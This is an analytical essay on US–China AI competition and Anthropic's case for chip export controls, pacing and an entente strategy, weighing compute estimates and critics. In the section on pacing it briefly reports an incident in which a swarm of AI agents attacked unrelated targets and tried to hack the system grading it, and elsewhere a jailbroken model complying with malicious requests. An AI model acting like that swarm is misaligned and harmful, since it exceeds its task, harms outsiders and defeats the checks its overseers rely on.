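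In *2028*, Anthropic projects that Huawei's output will be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The figures come from McGuire, who combined the two companies' published product plans with assumptions about how many chips each could make. Anthropic used his high case for Huawei, which assumes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. His middle case falls to 1 percent by 2027, so Anthropic chose the version less favorable to its own argument. McGuire supports the controls, but Epoch AI reaches a similar result by studying high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits Huawei most. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

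*2028* also says that with stronger restrictions the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic attributes this figure to "one study" but doesn't name it in the text. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note published on December 2, 2026, gives a similar figure, estimating that strict enforcement would double the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. The think tank Institute for Progress has published much higher ratios for chips made in 2026 alone.

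| Source | Comparison | Conditions | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Nvidia's and Huawei's output, 2026 | High output from Huawei | 25 times |
| Institute for Progress | US and Chinese compute made in 2026 | No exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
| Institute for Progress | Same | Unrestricted H200 sales | 1.2 to 6.7 times |
| Anthropic | Compute available to each country | Stronger restrictions | 11 times |
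| Rhodium Group | US stock and all compute open to Chinese firms, 2027 | Without stricter enforcement | 6 times |
| Rhodium Group | Same | Strict enforcement and no H200 licenses | 12 times |

Rhodium's comparison is the most useful for judging what Chinese labs can train, because it includes the chips they already own or rent. By that measure, the US advantage is large but far smaller than it looks from the 4 percent figure.

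### Could closing the leaks double the lead?

Anthropic says Chinese labs have kept up through two workarounds. The first is using American chips, either smuggled or rented in data centers outside China. Renting was mostly legal because US law covered chip sales but not remote access. *2028* cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

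The other is distillation. In January 2025 Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled American models. By May 2026 Anthropic was accusing Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. It asked for a law making such "distillation attacks" clearly illegal, help for labs to share information about them, and tighter chip rules with more money for enforcement. It wrote that these steps together might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

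*2028* does not show how Anthropic got that range, but McGuire's growth rate allows a rough check. If a frontier training run uses 4.2x more compute each year, a country with less compute reaches the same scale later by

delay in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(4.2)

A sixfold compute gap would give the US a 15-month lead and a twelvefold gap a 21-month lead, both within Anthropic's range. But by most measurements, China is only four to eight months behind. The compute gap may now be somewhat smaller than sixfold, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Chinese labs are probably also making up time in other ways, such as distillation, published research or better engineering. New laws could reduce distillation but would do little about the other two.

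So the claim depends on how much distillation contributes. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Chhabra's estimate that the lead averaged six to nine months in July 2026 and could have been a year to 18 months without distillation. Chhabra also said that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts linked to distillation every week. That suggests a huge effort, but the number of accounts doesn't measure how many months Chinese labs gain, and outsiders can't easily check because the labs hold the records. A 12-month lead looks plausible if enforcement works, but the evidence for a 24-month lead is much weaker.

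### The case for selling

Nvidia has the most obvious interest in selling chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". According to Rhodium, Huang's camp argues that tighter controls would push China toward self-reliance, while sales would keep it dependent on American technology. Huang has also said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Those two claims are hard to reconcile, because a country that close behind would not stay dependent for long.

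Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls. That is true, but the controls may still have added urgency. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that domestic chips had come to dominate the Chinese market. Huawei can, however, succeed in China while falling further behind foreign chipmakers. McGuire notes that the chips Huawei planned for 2026 had less processing power than its best chip of 2025.

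The objection is stronger over a longer period. Rhodium estimates that even with strict enforcement, the compute gap in 2030 will be 17-fold if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and only 5-fold if it grows fast.

A related worry is that scarcity forces Chinese labs to become more inventive. Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. Anthropic adds that labs need compute to run the experiments that produce better methods, so the country with more chips should also find more improvements. This argument is persuasive for the field as a whole, but a smaller lab could still find something its richer rivals missed.

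Opponents of H200 sales predicted large effects. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the licensing rule could allow up to a million chips, about four times what China could make that year after adjusting for power. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* put the cap at 890,000, enough to raise China's total processing power by over 250 percent. Actual sales were much lower. In July a US official told Congress that very few H200s had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter ending October 25, but Beijing kept most H200s out of the mainland.

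The Chinese government's refusal of the chips weakens both sides' forecasts. Chips did not reach China in the large numbers that hawks feared, and the government showed it would not accept the dependence Nvidia was counting on.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* takes a middle position. It objects that the January 2026 rule let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Americans did, without protecting the overall US advantage in compute. A cap on China's share of total compute would address Anthropic's concern more directly.

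### Dogma and self-interest

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares Anthropic's confidence to religious faith. He says he has heard since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away. In his research on more than ten general-purpose technologies, he found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding also rejects the choice between a commanding American lead and an authoritarian future, since many outcomes lie between them.

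Ding's strongest point is that if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, a one-year head start is worth less, and the controls have time to backfire by helping China build a chip industry that Washington cannot restrict. A reader commented under the article that Ding hardly considers whether AI could improve rapidly by building AI. Ding does mention the possibility, but his evidence is an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had to spend their Fridays cleaning up poor AI-written code. That is weak evidence for how a much stronger system would spread. "Dogma" is also too strong, because *2028* raises and answers the objections about innovation and self-reliance. But it does not consider the harm its policy would do if its timeline were wrong.

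Critics can also point to Anthropic's commercial interests. The controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and a ban on distillation would protect its product. Anthropic also needs chips, and McGuire says Nvidia can barely meet American demand, so limiting sales to China could leave more for Anthropic. Ding adds that Anthropic is poorly placed to complain about copying because it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books.

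Anthropic's best answer to the charge that its motive is commercial is that it has turned away business. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. Chhabra told the Senate that this put national security ahead of near-term profit and that, to his knowledge, no other frontier company had done as much. He gave no figure for the lost revenue. He also suggested restricting such customers' access across the industry, which would stop Anthropic's rivals from picking up the business. The ban is good evidence that Anthropic isn't motivated purely by short-term profit, but it is also consistent with a longer-term commercial motive. Either way, the estimates of Huawei's output don't depend on Anthropic's motives.

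Export controls have also hurt Anthropic directly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes the episode as a sign that the controls are expanding from chips to AI systems.

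### US policy in December 2026, and a test

US policy has changed repeatedly. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In January 2026 it began reviewing H200 sales case by case and imposing a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the US. It later approved ten Chinese buyers. That policy still stands, but Nvidia said on November 17, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping the chips.

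The US government has meanwhile moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a license since November 19 to supply advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned customers. It formally repeals most of a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, including a control on the export of model weights, the learned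 numbers that make up an AI model.

Commerce then added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist. On December 3, Huang told senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Congress is considering further controls.

The new rule offers a chance to test Anthropic's argument, which has so far been hard to prove wrong because its supporters can say the controls work if Chinese models fall behind, or that the controls leak if the models keep up. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. After that, if the controls work but leak, labs that depend on rented chips should release new models later or train smaller ones, and fall behind Chinese labs with more chips at home. If the controls don't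 work, a lab that uses only Chinese chips and does not distill American models should stay about as close to American models as before through several generations of models.

The limited evidence available favors leaks. McGuire reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, and *2028* quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted US chips "huge, really huge". These remarks show that chips matter, but not how many months the controls add to the US lead. The test will take time, because chips already in China will keep running and Beijing could still let in the H200s in Hong Kong. Anthropic's pause on releases could also make the result harder to interpret.

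## What is the lead meant to be used for?

Even if export controls work, they only give democracies more time. Amodei first explained what democracies should do with that time in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about AI's potential benefits. In it, he uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that is better than leading experts at most tasks, which he also calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

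### The entente strategy

Amodei expected powerful AI to cure diseases and reduce poverty, but he saw no strong reason for it to favor peace or democracy. He thought it would probably improve propaganda and surveillance, which would help autocrats. His "current guess" at the best response was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

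The coalition would then use military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to countries that support its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition to receive the benefits. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

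The term comes from the title of a paper that RAND, an American research organization, was then preparing. Two months later, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) likewise urged the US to work with allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and RAND's Jason Matheny, two of its four authors, later commented on drafts of Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

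Offering AI's benefits in exchange for support is in tension with a footnote in Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, which said that the goal was to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance and that everyone should be able to benefit from AI. If everyone gets the benefits, the coalition has little left to trade for support. It could share medicines with the whole world and reserve chips for members. The June 2026 essay does reserve chips for members, but it also discusses spreading AI's economic benefits within the coalition.

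Critics also question the focus on democracies. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, and that Americans should instead ask whether China is aggressive abroad. Amodei says in the DeepSeek essay that Beijing has behaved aggressively on the world stage and would be far less restrained if it matched the US in AI, but he gives this claim only a sentence. His strategy could also make the claim harder to judge, because a country facing a coalition that wants military superiority has a reason to arm, whatever its intentions.

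### An arms race or a suicide race

In *The Hopium Wars*, published the same month, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) attacked the strategy, especially the words "scaling quickly". He argued that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both sides will cut corners on safety. Tegmark called this a suicide race, in which everyone loses no matter who finishes first, because he expected companies to build human-level AI before anyone knew how to control it. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser.

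Tegmark proposed "tool AI" instead, meaning controllable systems that help people achieve specific goals. Each country would set binding safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could not deploy human-level AI until they could give quantitative safety guarantees. The US and China could then align their rules and press the rest of the world to follow. He thought waiting a couple of decades would be worth it.

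His argument depends on nobody solving the control problem in time. If someone does, the race can have a winner. One reader commented that the main question was whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader guessed that Amodei puts the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody intervenes, well above his estimate of an AI catastrophe. Another reader replied that the way to win is to reach an agreement, which is harder than refusing to race. Tegmark's plan has a similar weakness, since a government that thinks it can control human-level AI has a reason to build it while others wait.

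Amodei has since moved closer to Tegmark's position on domestic rules. In June 2026 he called for regulation modeled on aviation, with mandatory outside testing and government power to block unsafe models. In *2028*, Anthropic also accepts part of Tegmark's account of racing, warning that if Chinese labs are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing. Anthropic therefore concludes that the US needs a bigger lead. A bigger lead would ease the pressure from China, but American companies would still be racing one another.

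### Could a temporary lead last?

The 2024 essay says democracies might turn their AI superiority into a lasting advantage, but does not explain how. In January 2025, Amodei suggested that the advantage could last because AI can help build better AI.

If China follows the same path as the US six months behind, the gap in ability will widen when AI starts to speed up AI research, because the US will gain more ability each month. But China will still reach every level six months after the US did. For the lead to grow in months, something else has to hold China back. Anthropic's answer is China's shortage of compute for experiments, which would matter more once AI did the research. The US could also use its temporary superiority to stop China from catching up, which is closer to the stick in the entente strategy.

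A lead in models must also turn into power. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. But no measurement puts the lead anywhere near three years, and Anthropic's own goal is a lead of two years at most. In 2024, Amodei also expected factors other than intelligence to limit what AI could do. For example, even very intelligent designers need factories to produce drones.

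*2028* claims that a government could deploy some new military abilities within weeks, including autonomous targeting and the discovery of software flaws. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which need little new hardware, but much less so for a whole arsenal. Having better models for a few months is also unlikely to decide a conflict between great powers if nuclear deterrence holds. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, Amodei worried that powerful AI might weaken this deterrence by finding ways to locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, though he admitted that this might not be feasible.

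### From scaling quickly to slowing down

In that January essay, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for building it was too simple, and that if one company held back, others would build it almost as fast. If all the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. He thought democracies could slow down slightly if they denied China chips, because this would delay China by a few years and they could use that buffer to build AI more carefully. He didn't think the buffer could last longer, because China would eventually make its own chips. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

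In May, Anthropic said a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set rules for AI. It also argued that safety talks with China would go best if the US had a large advantage, because the US would have more leverage. As evidence that Chinese labs are less careful, it noted that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. It also cited a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These findings are a good reason to want American labs in front, but they don't show that a bigger American lead would make Chinese labs more careful.

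The June essay softened the entente strategy. The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit less aligned countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Members would keep control of their own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. They would share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend one another, and staying outside would become less and less attractive. Amodei still wanted the coalition to "contain and outcompete" regimes committed to repression.

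In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, which he calls pacing. He gave two reasons for his change of mind:

- Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Amodei feared that this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.
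- In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that had nothing to do with its task. It also tried to hack the system that graded its performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

Both reasons concern the danger of going fast, and neither answers Amodei's January objection that China would keep going. His plan answers it only in part. Companies in democracies would first admit outside evaluators, then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November he summarized this step as working with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

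The November essay adds a proposed law that would, among other things, make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei now calls it dangerous for any company to let AI build its own successors without human intervention and understanding. This creates a problem for the durable-advantage argument, because he had hoped this process would make a temporary lead last, and he now wants to restrain it. He still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

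### How much time does the lead buy?

In September, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. How much of that time could democracies gain on their own?

Suppose the US and China would normally progress at the same speed, with China L months behind. The democracies slow to a fraction r of that speed and China to a fraction c, where c is greater than r. Then:

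months until China draws level = L ÷ (c − r)

extra time gained by then = L × (1 − r) ÷ (c − r)

If China doesn't slow down, c is 1 and the extra time equals the lead. A gentle slowdown lasts longer than a sharp one, but it doesn't gain more time in total.

| Lead at the start | Most extra time before China draws level | Most extra time while staying 3 months ahead | How long half speed can last before China draws level |
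|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 9 months | 24 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 21 months | 48 months |

Most measurements put the present lead at four to eight months, and Anthropic's figure in May was "at least several months". If democracies slowed down alone, even an eight-month lead would give them four months less than one extra year before China caught up. A 12-month lead would cover the year but leave no margin. Only a lead near the top of Anthropic's target range would cover most of two years. Each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, so people who say that slowing down helps China are right about any slowdown China doesn't join.

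Anthropic hopes the US will have a larger lead by 2028, but the dangerous swarm Amodei described could arrive between March and September 2027. The US may therefore need to use the larger lead before it has one.

Chip controls could make a short lead last longer by slowing China. If the democracies went at half speed and China slowed by a quarter, a six-month lead would last two years and give them 12 extra months. tilmanr and Schaeffer suggested that China might also slow down because its labs depend on American models. Holding back public releases could strengthen this effect, since Chinese labs need access to a model to distill it. But a single theft of a leading model could erase the lead overnight.

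Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay AI progress by much less than a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These medians are highly uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. Democracies could probably accept such a delay on their own and stay ahead, although the longer one might use up most of their lead. Anthropic has also committed to try a 14-day waiting period, which by Lifland's estimate would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in place throughout.

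Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI far beyond human ability. Anthropic doesn't expect a lead long enough for that slowdown, so he thinks China's agreement is probably necessary. He and Amodei disagree partly about the goal, since Amodei said only that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. But in November Amodei also wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", without saying how long that would take. By Amodei's figures, China's agreement becomes necessary once the slowdown outlasts the lead, which at present would happen within the first year.

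Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan gives Beijing a clearer signal than Amodei's does. But the lead is so short that the US could lose most of it during talks before finding out whether China would agree.

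### What would China get?

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the US must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. This exposes a gap in Amodei's third step, because China has less reason to slow down if Washington keeps restricting chips whatever China does. Export controls work as a bargaining tool only if the US is willing to relax them in return for something.

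Under the June coalition, China can get chips only by joining. But members must reject AI-powered repression, and Anthropic accuses Beijing of using facial recognition and mass data collection to repress people in Xinjiang. To join, China would have to change how it governs as well as how fast it builds AI. Trading chips for verified pacing alone would require less of Beijing, but in January Amodei opposed selling China chips even if powerful AI were much further away than he expected.

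He reasonably worries that China could take the chips, break the agreement and catch up, and that outsiders might not notice in time. Evaluators inside American companies can't check what happens in Chinese ones, so Beijing would have to allow comparable inspections. The September essay acknowledges that compliance is hard to verify. Sharing safety research or warnings about accidents would require less trust, but it wouldn't slow either side down.

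Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that month, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted in *AI Safety* that the two would agree on little about AI. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The White House then took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The US lead was still only months at the time, so some cooperation was possible without the large advantage Anthropic recommends. But a hotline doesn't require either country to give up any progress, so it is weak evidence of whether China would agree to slow down.
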